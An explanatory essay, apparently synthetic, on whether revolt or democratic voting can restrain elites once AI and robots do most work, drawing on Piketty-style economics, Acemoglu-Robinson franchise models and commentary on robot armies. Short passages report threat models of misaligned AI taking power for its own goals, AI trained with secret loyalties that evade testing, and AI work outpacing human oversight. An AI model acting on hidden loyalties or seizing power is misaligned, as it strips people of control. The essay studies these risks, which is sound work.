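# Can popular revolt or democratic politics stop elites from capturing power in an AI-transformed economy?

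## What the question is and what it assumes

Elite capture occurs when a small group steers public decisions for its own benefit, regardless of the formal rules. It can happen even in a country that holds elections on schedule. The elite here is the small group that owns most productive capital or holds the top posts in the state, the armed forces and the AI companies. Its members need not like one another or want the same things, and much of the debate depends on whether they do.

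An AI-transformed economy is one in which AI and robots do most of the work that people are now paid to do. No country has such an economy yet. If one arrives, ordinary people may lose some of the means they have used to keep the powerful in check. Writers on the subject disagree about which ones they would lose and whether the rest would be enough.

One of those means is to withhold work. A strike hurts an employer who has no other way to get the job done, and it can win terms even against automation. Dorrell recounts in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the studios' use of AI in scriptwriting, and that US dockworkers later won protection against fully automated equipment. Work also gives people indirect influence over government, because a state that depends on taxes from wages has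 an interest in keeping wage earners healthy and educated. The argument that AI will break this link is called the "intelligence curse".

People can also threaten revolt, the overthrow of those in power by force or mass disobedience. The threat can work without an uprising if those in power believe it. A revolt differs from a coup, in which a small group, usually from within the state or its armed forces, seizes power illegally. A coup may replace the rulers without benefiting the public.

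People can also vote. The franchise is the right to vote, or the part of the population that has it. Voting changes who has legal authority with far less harm than a revolt, but it works only if officials, courts and soldiers accept the result.

AI would affect these powers unequally. Full automation would end the power to withhold work almost by definition, since employers don't need to bargain with strikers whom machines can replace. Revolt would presumably get harder if machines took over policing and fighting, though how much harder is in dispute. Automation doesn't change the legal right to vote, because people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the vote can remain effective once strikes and revolts have lost their force.

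### Why AI might concentrate wealth

Elites can hold power without great wealth, but the usual argument starts from wealth. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich save more than the poor and earn better returns on their savings, so without strong redistribution, inequality grows from generation to generation until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel say they think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

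Their reason is the way capital and labour combine. Capital here means everything productive besides labour, from a barber's scissors to factory equipment. So far the two have been complements. A workshop with more hammers than workers gains little from another hammer, while each worker becomes more valuable. When the rich accumulated capital, they pushed down the return on each unit of it and pushed up wages. As a result, the owners' share of income in developed countries has stayed between about 20% and 40%.

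Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily firms swap labour for capital when the relative price changes. In a standard textbook model with technology held fixed, the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. More capital per worker lowers the owners' share of income when σ is below 1, because the exponent is negative, and raises it when σ is above 1. Suppose owners start with 30% of income and capital per worker then rises fourfold. Their share falls to about 10% if σ is 0.5 and rises to about 46% if σ is 2. If σ is 2 and capital per worker reaches a hundred times its starting level, their share rises to 81%.

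Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for low substitutability, at least in the United States. The owners' share of income has held roughly steady instead of collapsing because labour-saving inventions have kept adding to what each worker can do with more capital. Trammell and Patel expect AI and robotics to bring high substitutability. In their view, robots that can do everything workers do will stay useful as they multiply, and the owners' share will then approach 100%. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) disputes that last step, because a rising share may level off well short of 100%.

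The prediction applies only to full automation. If AI is enormously productive but people remain necessary for some important goods and services, demand for their labour goes up and the labour share, the part of national income that people receive for work, could rise. Trammell and Patel added a note to the essay in January 2026 defining full automation as a situation in which machines could feasibly produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. The prediction is about how income is divided, so people might still work in that world and earn very high wages in absolute terms.

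They measure how unequal the fractions would be with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. They put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to around 0.75, the same as the wealth Gini. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

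They expect worse than 0.75, because people do not hold the same mix of assets. The poorer half of Americans keep about half their wealth in housing, which does not help make robots or computers. The wealthiest 1% own 54% of the public stock held by households, while the bottom half own 1%. Private companies, which mostly only large investors can buy into, have grown from 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Any lasting difference in saving habits or returns would also compound, with no fall in the return on capital to correct it.

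They therefore conclude that a global and highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, would be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from growing extreme. They argue that a flat tax would not be enough, because ownership would keep concentrating even if the state shared out the proceeds equally. The tax has to be global because robot factories can go anywhere. If investors send all their new investment to the lower-taxed of two countries, that country will hold twice as much capital as the other after about a decade at a return of 5% a year, or after one year at a return of 100%. In a note to the essay, they qualify the claim slightly, saying that a consumption tax could even out what people have left after tax, though it would slow growth in much the same way and would still let wealth itself diverge.

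Extreme inequality of this kind is different from elite capture, because rich people can live under laws that others write. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should get easier for as long as democracy lasts, because a government would no longer need to reward hard work and enterprise. They also grant that a ruling elite with an obedient robotic military might put down a revolution even without popular support. Their remedy therefore assumes an answer to the political question, since someone has to levy the tax on the people best placed to resist it.

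### What has happened by late 2026

US statistics show workers' share of income at a record low and very little loss of work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the labour share in non-farm business, which makes up about three-quarters of the economy, was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Press reports often give 52.8%, which the Bureau published in September for the second quarter. Revised national accounts have since raised that estimate, so 53.0% is now the record low. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all US income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

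Most of the decline is older than the current generation of AI. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the business-sector share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. At least nine of the thirteen lost percentage points had therefore gone before chatbots mattered economically. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in November 2026 that the fall had sped up after the pandemic and was particularly steep over the past year. That timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't establish one. According to the summary of his speech in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Barr attributed part of the decline to changes in how income is assigned to labour or capital. For the rest, he listed researchers' explanations, which were technology,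 industries with fewer competitors and weaker bargaining power.

Hours worked in non-farm business were only 0.2% higher in the third quarter than a year before, while output was 2.3% higher, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Hourly pay rose 1.0% after inflation while output per hour rose 2.1%, so workers received a smaller share of what they produced. Barr spoke of "relatively little displacement" so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), but he saw signs that AI was replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. Wealth was already concentrated, with the top tenth of US households holding nearly three-quarters of it and the bottom half about 2%, EconoTimes reported from the central bank's latest survey.

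The rest is projection. Gioino (2026), in *Fed governor lays out 3 AI scenarios*, reported that Barr had sketched three futures in February, one with a large population of "unemployable" workers. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Dorrell describes, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, or collapse if machines come to do every task.

Trammell and Patel put no date on full automation, but they cite a survey of 2,778 AI researchers whose median forecast for machines able to automate all human work was just after 2100. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites another result from what appears to be the same survey, an even chance that AI can do all human *tasks* by 2047. Neither date deserves much weight, because two such similar questions should not produce answers more than fifty years apart,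 and the researchers gave them in 2023, before much of the recent progress.

### The assumption that AI obeys

Most of the debate assumes that AI does what its owners or commanders want. The robotic soldiers in these arguments follow orders, and the robot factories pay their profits to shareholders. 80,000 Hours distinguishes the danger that people use AI systems they control to take power from the danger that misaligned systems, pursuing their own goals, take power themselves. Some of the same conditions favour both. A workforce or army that needs no human cooperation removes an obstacle for whoever directs it, or for the machines themselves if no one controls them.

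An obedient AI may not obey the person whom the constitution puts in command. 80,000 Hours considers several ways this could happen. Developers might train military AI to be loyal to a head of government instead of to the law. An AI company's leaders, or a foreign state, might build in a secret loyalty that testing fails to find. A sufficiently skilled attacker might also hack the systems.

If AI does not obey anyone, the rich and the generals would be in roughly the same position as everyone else, and how people divide power among themselves would matter much less. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay, writing as one of the team behind the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper, thought it more likely that AIs would end up owning the capital and that the share held by humans, rich and poor together, would fall to roughly zero. Taxing wealthy people would then do little to help.

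If AI does obey, there are four competing views. Pessimists hold that neither revolt nor voting will restrain elites, because crowds cannot defeat machines that never refuse an order and money can win elections. Others answer that voters keep legal control of the state, so they can tax and regulate whoever owns the machines. A third group hopes that quarrels among elites may lead them to check one another even when the public cannot. A fourth argues that an army strong enough to protect an elite could also remove it, so the owners of an automated economy may have most to fear from the people who command its weapons.

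## The case that neither revolt nor voting will restrain elites

The pessimistic argument is older than the current generation of AI. The economics writer Noah Smith made a version of it in 2014, in a blog post, *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, and an article for the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society like we haven't seen in 700 years*. Later writers have added claims about soldiers, elections and the motives of the rich. The full argument needs five premises, and no one writer supplies all of them:

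1. Elites shared wealth and power partly because they needed other people's work, taxes and military service. Full automation ends that need.
2. Revolt was a threat because large numbers of people with cheap guns could wear down an army. Once robot armies cost less than infantry, numbers stop counting.
3. Rulers also had to fear that soldiers and police would refuse orders or change sides. Obedient machines will do neither.
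4. People will still vote, but money shapes laws and public opinion, and the owners of AI will have most of the money.
5. An elite that neither needs nor fears the public will not pay to support it.

If all five hold, neither revolt nor voting will restrain the elite.

The pessimist needs both the premise about crowds, which concerns strength, and the premise about soldiers, which concerns obedience. An army may be strong enough to defeat a crowd and still refuse to fire on it. Refusals also encourage more refusals, because once some guards expect the ruler to fall, they have reason to change sides early, which makes the fall more likely and gives other guards the same reason. Machines that can defeat any crowd don't remove this risk if they need human operators, who can refuse. Even if machines always obey, the crowd may still win if the state has too few of them.

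### Crowds against robot armies

According to Smith, the strongest fighter on a battlefield in 1400 was a mounted archer, a nobleman who had trained for war all his life. Later, a farmer with a gun and two weeks' training could shoot him off his horse. Armies came to depend on large numbers of ordinary people, whom rulers had to motivate, and Smith calls the result "People Power". He argues that it survived tanks and bombers because these weapons are so expensive that cheap infantry can still exhaust a rich country. He points to how much more the United States spent in Afghanistan and Iraq than its opponents did. He says that even Stalin and Mao needed popular support, and that their regimes softened after they lost it.

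He expects People Power to end when robot armies become more cost-effective than human infantry. Cheap guns strengthened the public because each gun needs a person to carry it, so anyone who wanted a large force had to win over many people. Cheap drones may not have the same effect, because someone with enough money could buy a large autonomous force without that support. The people he calls Robot Lords, who own both the machines that work and the machines that fight, could then refuse to pay the taxes that would support everyone else. He compares them to the governments of Saudi Arabia, Russia and Iran, which live on natural resources and spend heavily to prevent rebellion, and asks what such countries will look like when repression gets cheaper.

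History only modestly supports this premise. Smith says the gun "might have been" what freed the peasants, and he lists the printing press, capitalism and the sailing ship as other candidates. The timing also fits poorly. If guns began to displace noblemen soon after 1400, the first of Britain's great voting reforms, in 1832, still came more than four centuries later. Guns may have been necessary for political equality, but they clearly weren't enough, and something else must explain when it arrived.

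In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), Smith declared his military forecast vindicated. He quotes the analyst Michael Kofman's report that drones cause most daily casualties in Ukraine. But people still pilot most of those drones, and a shortage of skilled pilots limits how many drones can fly at once. Fog, wind and rain also ground or hamper them, and artillery remains important. The war has confirmed that drones can dominate infantry, but it hasn't yet shown that a few people can field an army without the help of many others, which is what matters for revolt. Smith expects drones to become autonomous soon and notes that Ukraine has already experimented with autonomous swarms.

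He also draws a different political lesson in 2025. Writing about rivalry between countries, he says war will need more capital and knowledge and less labour, and he wants liberal democracies to reorganise so they can compete. To win such a war, a country may still need many capable citizens to design and build its weapons, at least until machines do that work too.

### Soldiers who can refuse

*The benevolence of the butcher* (2023), a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that revolts will be pointless because a robot army will never hesitate to shoot and will never turn on its master out of sympathy for the crowd. A commenter adds that anyone building a private army today has to recruit many people, any of whom might inform the authorities, while someone with sole control of an AI army would have no recruits to worry about.

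*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people might lose influence without a sudden takeover by machines. It describes two ways in which reliance on human forces restrains a government. The government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers come from, because the army might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints. The paper adds that surveillance could let a state predict unrest and stop it before it builds. Protesters would then never learn whether they could have won or whether the soldiers would have fired.

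It is less clear how much automation this premise requires. An army with robot infantry may still depend on people who repair the robots, supply them with ammunition and electricity, write their software and relay orders to them. Any of these people can refuse. A ruler would still need some willing helpers, though far fewer than before, and could choose them more carefully. The premise also rests on the assumption that the machines obey the ruler.

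### Votes and money

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which money erodes democratic control. Companies profit by replacing workers with AI, so they use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion in favour of doing so, and the resulting laws make them wealthier still. As a precedent, they cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example is better evidence that a rich industry can delay a law for a long time than that it can prevent one permanently.

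The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that companies could influence governments without campaign donations. If a few companies supply much of the world's cognitive work, they could deny a country access to it, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. Automation would then transfer the power to strike from workers to the owners of the machines. A government facing that threat might drop a tax that most voters wanted.

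Voting could also lose its effect without anyone buying influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that politicians may come to rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections would continue, but citizens and even politicians would have less and less say in the decisions. Redistribution would not necessarily help, because the state has economic leverage over people who live mainly on its payments.

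Of the five premises, the one about money has the least support in these works. Whether campaign spending can decide elections is an empirical question, and the tobacco example provides little evidence on it. But the pessimist has a second argument about voting that doesn't depend on money, which is that voting rights need someone to enforce them. If a government cancels an election today, people can strike and fill the streets, and they can hope that soldiers will refuse to clear them. If automation has made strikes, protests and soldiers' refusals useless, the right to vote lasts only as long as whoever controls the machines chooses to respect it. So a finding that money has little effect on elections would weaken the case against voting without defeating it, because the premises about crowds and soldiers would still be reasons to doubt that voting rights can be enforced.

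### Why the rich would stop sharing

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states came to educate their people and give them political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even autocracies had this reason to invest in their populations. *The benevolence of the butcher*, named for Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the butcher's self-interest and not from his benevolence, applies the same idea to markets. Machines have raised living standards because they multiplied what each worker could produce, so owners still needed workers. An AI that replaces the worker leaves no labor to multiply, so owners no longer have that need.

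*The benevolence of the butcher* imagines about 10,000 people who own all the AI systems and robots. They could trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves, and nothing in the economy would stop them. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has proposed a tax on capital to pay everyone a basic income, but the paper argues that this amounts to relying on benevolence. Carvalho similarly concludes that elites would have a reason to unwind twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks competition policy could help prevent it.

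Owners might pay to support the public even if they had no reason to. In an economy rich enough to automate everything, they could support the whole population at a small cost to themselves, and some would probably want to. A pessimist can reasonably reply that people would then live on a gift the owners could withdraw. This supports the weaker conclusion that the public would be dependent, but it doesn't show that the public would be destitute.

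Because of this worry about dependence, *The benevolence of the butcher* considers giving each citizen a share of control over the AI systems themselves. Shares in AI companies are only pieces of paper if a handful of people control the systems. The writer suggests that every order to the AI might require a cryptographic key split among the population. Large groups could then block an order, though no single person should be able to bring the country to a halt. The writer doesn't know how to build this and worries that it would work only inside one country.

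*Gradual Disempowerment* supports several of the premises but not the conclusion. It warns that people in general, including those at the top, could lose influence. The argument that elites will go unrestrained depends on the assumption that owners stay in control of what they own.

### Why elites would ever grant the vote

All of these writers assume that elites have shared power when they had to. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a mathematical model of how that could happen, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2001) and a book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), none of which is about AI. They asked why nineteenth-century elites let poorer people vote when those people would predictably vote to tax the rich, and answered that the elites feared revolution. Historians and economists have tested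 that answer against the historical record.

In the book's simplest version, society consists of a rich elite and a much larger public. The elite receives a share θ of all income, and the public receives the rest, 1 − θ. A revolution always succeeds, but it destroys a share μ of the economy, and the public divides what is left, 1 − μ. The public gains by revolting when 1 − μ is greater than 1 − θ, that is, when θ is greater than μ. (In the 2000 article, μ stands for the share that survives, so the formulas there look reversed.) For example, if the economy produces 100 units of income, the elite takes 60, and a revolution would destroy 30, then revolting would raise the public's income from 40 to 70.

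The elite can prevent this by making concessions, such as a tax that funds transfers to the public, by using repression, or by extending the franchise and letting the public set the taxes. Concessions look cheapest. In the example, if the elite is a tiny part of the population and taxation wastes nothing, a 50% tax on everyone, shared out equally, would lift the public from 40 to 70. The elite would keep about 30, whereas a revolution would leave it with nothing.

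The public may not believe the elite's offer. A war, a bad harvest or a depression can make revolt possible for a time, but organisers find it hard to keep people mobilised, and the opportunity passes. The elite then still sets the taxes but no longer has a reason to pay. A contract can't solve this problem as it does in business, because the elite controls the state, and the state runs the courts that would enforce it. The prospect of future dealings with the public may lead the elite to keep its promise, but only if the public can expect to threaten it again before long.

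For example, suppose the elite could raise the public's income from 40 to 80 at most, and would do so only in years when revolt was possible. If revolt is possible in one year out of ten, the public can expect an average of 44 over the long run. It would get 70 by revolting now, so even the elite's most generous offer would not prevent a revolt. Giving people the vote solves the problem because those who benefit from the taxes then set them, and will go on setting them after the threat has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson compare this kind of solution to a post-dated cheque, which the trader can cash whether or not the customer still wants to pay. In the example, voters can expect 80 every year, so they have no reason to revolt.

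With the same numbers, if revolt were possible in eight years out of ten, the elite's payments would bring the public an average of 72, more than the 70 it could get by revolting. The elite could then keep power by continuing to pay. A frequent threat of revolt therefore makes the elite less likely to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this is why Germany, with the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got full democracy. In 2018 they issued *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction*. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on that correction, explains that it concerns the article's first proposition, which states this result. The exact point at which threats become frequent enough for payments to suffice should therefore be treated with some caution, but the reason for distrusting a promise made under a passing threat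 doesn't depend on it.

In its account of their 2024 Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) explains that bad institutions often persist because of this commitment problem, even when they leave society as a whole worse off.

### What the model implies about automation

Applied to AI, the model supports the pessimist's suspicion of promised basic incomes. The threat of revolt is temporary if automation will end it for good, so owners who promise an income now, while they still need workers and soldiers, will have no reason to keep the promise later. By the model's logic, people who want a share of an automated economy should seek control over institutions while they still have leverage, and should give little weight to pledges.

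Citizens of most rich countries already have the vote, though, so their problem is keeping it. The 2000 article assumes that an elite can't take the vote back, because this becomes difficult once political parties have formed, but the 2001 article drops that assumption. Democracies tax the rich, who may prefer a coup if the taxes they would avoid in later years outweigh the disruption. Acemoglu and Robinson find that coups are more tempting in very unequal countries, where voters choose higher taxes, and in recessions, when there is less income to lose from the turmoil. The public would like to prevent a coup by promising to keep taxes low, but nobody can hold future voters to that promise, just as nobody can hold the elite to its own promises.

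Automation would make inequality worse and repression easier, and both changes favour the elite. It might also make a coup less disruptive to the economy, since machines would keep working through a political crisis when people might stay at home. However, elites might have less reason to stage a coup. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, elites resist democracy more when their wealth is easy to tax, as land is. Trammell and Patel point out that robot factories can go wherever taxes are lowest, and owners who can move their capital abroad have less to fear from voters. But the vote would also be worth less to voters, because they could not easily tax that capital.

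Fear of revolt can't fully explain how much countries redistribute. In *Crisis without Collapse*, a theoretical paper on why capitalism has survived its crises, Ova (2026) holds that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolt requires. The paper compares the United States, Britain and Finland in 2019. Their Gini coefficients for income were almost the same before taxes and transfers, at 0.505, 0.508 and 0.512, but afterwards they were 0.395, 0.366 and 0.273. Ova cautions that differences in pensions and employment account for part of the similarity before taxes and transfers. Still, it is hard to believe that Finland redistributes so much more because Finns are closer to revolution than Americans are. Elections and party politics are a more natural explanation, and the simplest form of Ova's model leaves them out.

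### When revolt pays

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a revolution always succeeds, which is precisely what the pessimist denies. A simple extension of their model, which is not in their work, gives revolt a chance of success p and supposes that failed rebels end up with nothing. The expected gain from revolt is then p(1 − μ), and revolt pays when

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

Suppose again that a revolution would destroy 30% of an economy of 100 units (μ = 0.3). If the elite's share of income is 60%, the public gives up 40 units for a chance at 70, so revolt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 57%. That threshold falls to about 29% if the elite's share is 80%, and to about 7% if it is 95%, because the public then risks only 5 units to win the same 70.

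Automation therefore raises the prize of revolt, because the elite holds more of the economy, but lowers the chance of winning. The pessimistic argument holds only if the chance falls faster than the prize rises. In this example, the minimum chance of success that makes revolt worthwhile is proportional to the public's share of income, so it falls by a factor of eight when that share drops from 40% to 5%. Revolt would still be worthwhile if the actual chance of success fell from 60% to 10%, but not if it fell to 5%.

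Even if the pessimist is wrong that revolt would never be worth attempting, the threat of it may win the public very little. The elite can buy the public off, and the less likely a revolt is to succeed, the smaller the transfer needed. If the elite has 95% of income and a revolt is certain to succeed, the elite would have to tax income at about 68% and share out the proceeds to make the public indifferent between revolting and staying at home. If the chance of success is 10%, a tax of about 2% would be enough.

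The share that a revolution destroys, μ, may not stay at 30% either. In the past, rebels who seized a factory could usually run it because they included its workers. If the owners of an automated economy could disable their machines before losing them, rebels might take over very little. With μ at 90% and the elite's share at 95%, a revolt would need a 50% chance of success to be worthwhile, up from 7% with μ at 30%. But if engineers who could restart the machines joined the rebels, μ might be quite low.

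### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that failed rebels lose only their income. The figures fall so steeply because people with almost no income then have almost nothing to lose. But failed rebels may also be killed or imprisoned. The table shows how the chance of success they would need changes if they also stand to lose something they value as much as an average income.

| Elite's share of income | Chance needed if failure costs only income | Chance needed if failure also costs the equivalent of an average income |
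|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 82% |
| 80% | 29% | 71% |
| 95% | 7% | 62% |

With this extra cost, a rise in the elite's share from 60% to 95% lowers the chance of success needed by only a quarter. Most people presumably value their lives at more than that, so fear of death makes the pessimist's case much easier to make. The effect depends on how harshly a government punishes failure. When the book discusses the costs of taking part, it assumes that failed rebels keep their old income and everyone who joins pays a fixed cost. If that cost is a tenth of average income, the same rise in the elite's share lowers the chance needed from 33% to 15%.

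The example also treats the public as one person making one decision. Everyone gains from a successful revolution whether or not they took part, and a single participant rarely changes the result. Each person therefore does better to stay home and let others take the risk, which economists call free riding. If everyone reasons this way, there is no revolt, even when all would gain from one.

Acemoglu and Robinson describe how rebel movements have overcome this. Some persuade their members that taking part is worthwhile in itself. Others offer rewards that people can keep even if the revolution fails, or reserve the gains for those who join. The Viet Minh, the communist-led movement that fought French rule in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated, even though its leaders favoured collective farms. Peasants then went out of their way to warn its members when French soldiers were near.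 A movement in an automated economy might find it harder to offer such rewards. Rebels can divide up fields as they capture each village, but a data centre is of little use in pieces, and its output may be worth nothing to them until they and their allies control the whole system.

In Ova's model, people join a revolt only after a sharp fall in their living standards, and they gradually get used to the fall. The opportunity for revolt lasts roughly (1/γ) ln(Δ/ε) years, where Δ is the size of the fall, ε is the smallest fall that would still make people willing to act, and γ is the speed at which they adapt. Using adaptation rates from happiness research, Ova estimates that the opportunity lasts about four to nine years. Because the formula is logarithmic, doubling Δ adds only 1.4 to 3.1 years. People must also expect others to turn out, and Ova argues that personalised news feeds make this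 less likely than city squares or a single broadcast did, because nobody can tell what everyone else has seen. These results come from a model, not from measurements of revolts, but they suggest that a slow loss of income could be politically safer for an elite than a sudden one.

Living standards may not fall. The example depends only on shares of income, so it gives the same answer for a poor economy and a rich one. Suppose automation makes the economy twenty times larger while the public's share drops from 40% to 5%. The public's total income would then be two and a half times what it was. By the formula, the public would have far more reason to revolt, because the prize would have grown even more than its income. A commenter under *The benevolence of the butcher* objects that people with material security don't risk their lives for a possible improvement that might turn out to be a totalitarian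 nightmare. But the public would receive that 5% only through assets, wages or transfers, and the poorer half of American households own very little. If wages disappeared, most of them would live mainly on transfers, and their willingness to accept the new order would depend on whether the transfers continued.

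## The case that voters keep control

People who lived on government transfers would depend on whoever set them, which in a democracy is ultimately the electorate. Optimists argue that voters would keep this control even after work had lost its value. The fullest version of their argument is in the comments on the post *The benevolence of the butcher*. One commenter agrees with pessimists that human labour will have no real economic value in the long run, but argues that the easiest way for everyone to benefit is for states to own or tax capital and spend the proceeds on their citizens.

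### Owners need the state too

The post claims that a basic income would rest on benevolence, but the commenter replies that states collect taxes under threat of force. A state that owned the machines wouldn't need that threat. Citizens would then depend on the state, but they would have formal power over it through the vote.

Owners depend on the state as well. A shareholder in a robot factory relies on the police and courts to uphold her legal title, since she doesn't guard the factory or run its machines herself. The commenter reckons that this state-backed title is 99.9% of what capitalists have, and suggests that without a state, others would simply take their property. Under full automation, the factory would need its shareholders no more than its former workers, so if people lose everything once nobody needs them, owners should lose everything too. A pessimist who thinks the vote offers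 little protection therefore has to explain why legal title would offer more.

One answer is that some owners would have more than a legal claim to their machines. If the machines obey only the person with the password, that person doesn't need a court's help. The dispute is then over who actually controls the machines, especially the armed ones. The commenter expects governments to keep that control, because they have the right and the motive to stop rich people from building armies. If Elon Musk started building thousands of automated tanks for his own purposes, the federal government would get involved. US defence contractors could in theory already equip a force to overthrow the government, but in practice they are nowhere near being able to. Owners who only wanted to trade among themselves would also have to seize the world's natural resources, or the people they left behind would eventually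 build their own AI.

If machines carry out every order, as the pessimist assumes, that can also help voters. Today a law depends on many officials, police officers and soldiers, who each have some freedom to ignore it. Machines that reliably did what their designers intended would bring actual authority closer to legal authority. The commenter sees no reason why this should favour owners, who have legal control of their assets, over a government, which has legal control of the armed forces and the power to tax. The government could use such machines to enforce taxes on billionaires.

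But voters only choose the leaders who give the orders, and perfectly obedient forces could help a leader ignore the next election. Another commenter worries less about private armies than about a head of state or a group of officers taking power with forces that an earlier government had automated without much thought for safeguards. The reply is that reliable AI makes it much easier both to build an army that answers to one person and to make sure that AI follows the law. Voters would benefit only if the machines followed the law even when their commanders ordered otherwise, and if somebody checked that they did. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that AI labour will become too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely.

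### Does democracy depend on work?

One commenter doubts that US democracy survives mainly because workers receive about 60% of income rather than none, though they think it reasonably likely that it will collapse one day for other reasons. Systems of power often last even when they have little to do with anyone's physical importance. Subjects could always have ignored or executed their king, but mostly they didn't. Democracies should be more stable than monarchies because they have fewer challengers with a plausible claim to rule and a better way of choosing the next ruler.

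The post answers that people did get rid of kings, including Charles I and Louis XVI, when the kings betrayed their trust. Feudalism crumbled once firearms and industry had made it obsolete. By analogy, democratic institutions might survive the end of work for a while out of inertia, until those in power noticed what they could get away with. But feudal institutions took centuries to disappear, and a democracy that could last even a few decades on inertia would have time to adapt, though AI may well change things faster than firearms did.

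A better test is how democracies treat people who already do no paid work. A third commenter points out that the elderly and the sick won their rights without striking, helped by sympathy from working people and by members of the elite who sincerely believed in liberalism or socialism. Pensioners in rich countries can't strike or fight, but they vote, and governments pay them. This is evidence that the vote can protect people who have no economic leverage. However, pensioners live among workers who are related to them and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, all voters would be in the pensioners' position, and their only possible allies with power beyond the vote would be owners, officials and commanders.

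In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley sides with the pessimist on this point, suggesting that democracy may be "a lucky passing phase" that depends on powerful people needing everyone else.

In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, the blogger thezvi agrees with the optimists that voters would bring about massive redistribution if democratic control lasted while inequality became extreme. Thezvi argues that the mobility of capital would not make this impossible, because major powers can restrict its movement and impose their will on weaker jurisdictions. But thezvi doubts that voters would remain one of the main sources of power once they had neither economic nor military weight. Any support they received would then be charity, even if it came from the government.

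Hardly anyone in this debate thinks voters would choose to starve. Voters could also regulate AI directly. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that they might ban AI from critical sectors, license AI-run companies to grow only as they prove trustworthy, or require developers to train systems in different ways so that the systems don't all end up with the same goals. These measures depend on people keeping the power to vote and regulate, and Masley and thezvi question whether they will.

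### What would have to replace revolt

The commenter who defends democracy concedes that the possibility of a revolution or coup is "an important sanity check on political systems" today, and that much of the system of checks and balances works by involving large numbers of people. Because automation would remove many of those people, the commenter says, formal chains of command would matter much more and might need stronger formal checks.

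Keeping voters in control poses some hard practical problems. An army can test a tank more easily than it can check software for hidden loyalties. Violent revolution has always required many people to break the law together, and AI may make large-scale law-breaking easier to organise. Taxes on capital gains are inefficient and unlikely to raise much revenue, and one commenter expects legislators to put off fixing them until they have to. If legislators don't fix them, the median income could fall far below the average.

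The commenter says there are plenty of ways to try to keep an automated army under civilian control but doesn't describe them, which leaves a gap at the most important point in the argument. Fisher, in *liberty by design up to speed version*, does address timing, and wants the safeguards to arrive together with the machines. Fisher warns that if the United States automates its military and executive branch without also upgrading its checks and balances, it will hand its leaders so much power that Americans "may never be free again". Fisher's timing seems right, because a legislature that waited to see how a new automated army behaved might by then be unable to restrain it.

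### Acting before the leverage goes

Democracies can address these problems before automation is complete. *Let them eat Nvidia chips*, another reply to Trammell and Patel, complains that they pay too little attention to the transition. A few owners could live in luxury behind a robot army while everyone else starved, but only if that world arrived overnight. If it came gradually, people would see their lives getting worse and force redistribution, revolt, support a coup, or elect someone who promised to resist, all before the robot army existed. As evidence, the essay points to the populist parties that hold office in many countries because of popular grievances, even though people in developed countries are better off than ever. Voters who are already this angry would be very unlikely to accept a real collapse in living standards without resisting.

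The essay also quotes Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery. In *AI and the Human Condition*, Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI doing everything while the property laws of 2025 still apply. He expects ideas about property to shift as abundance arrives. He also expects people to find new work, as they did when farming went from employing 81% of Americans in 1810 to about 1% two centuries later. But he doubts that the problem needs attention before AI takes off, particularly when the economy needs so much investment, and he doesn't argue that voters should use their leverage while they have it.

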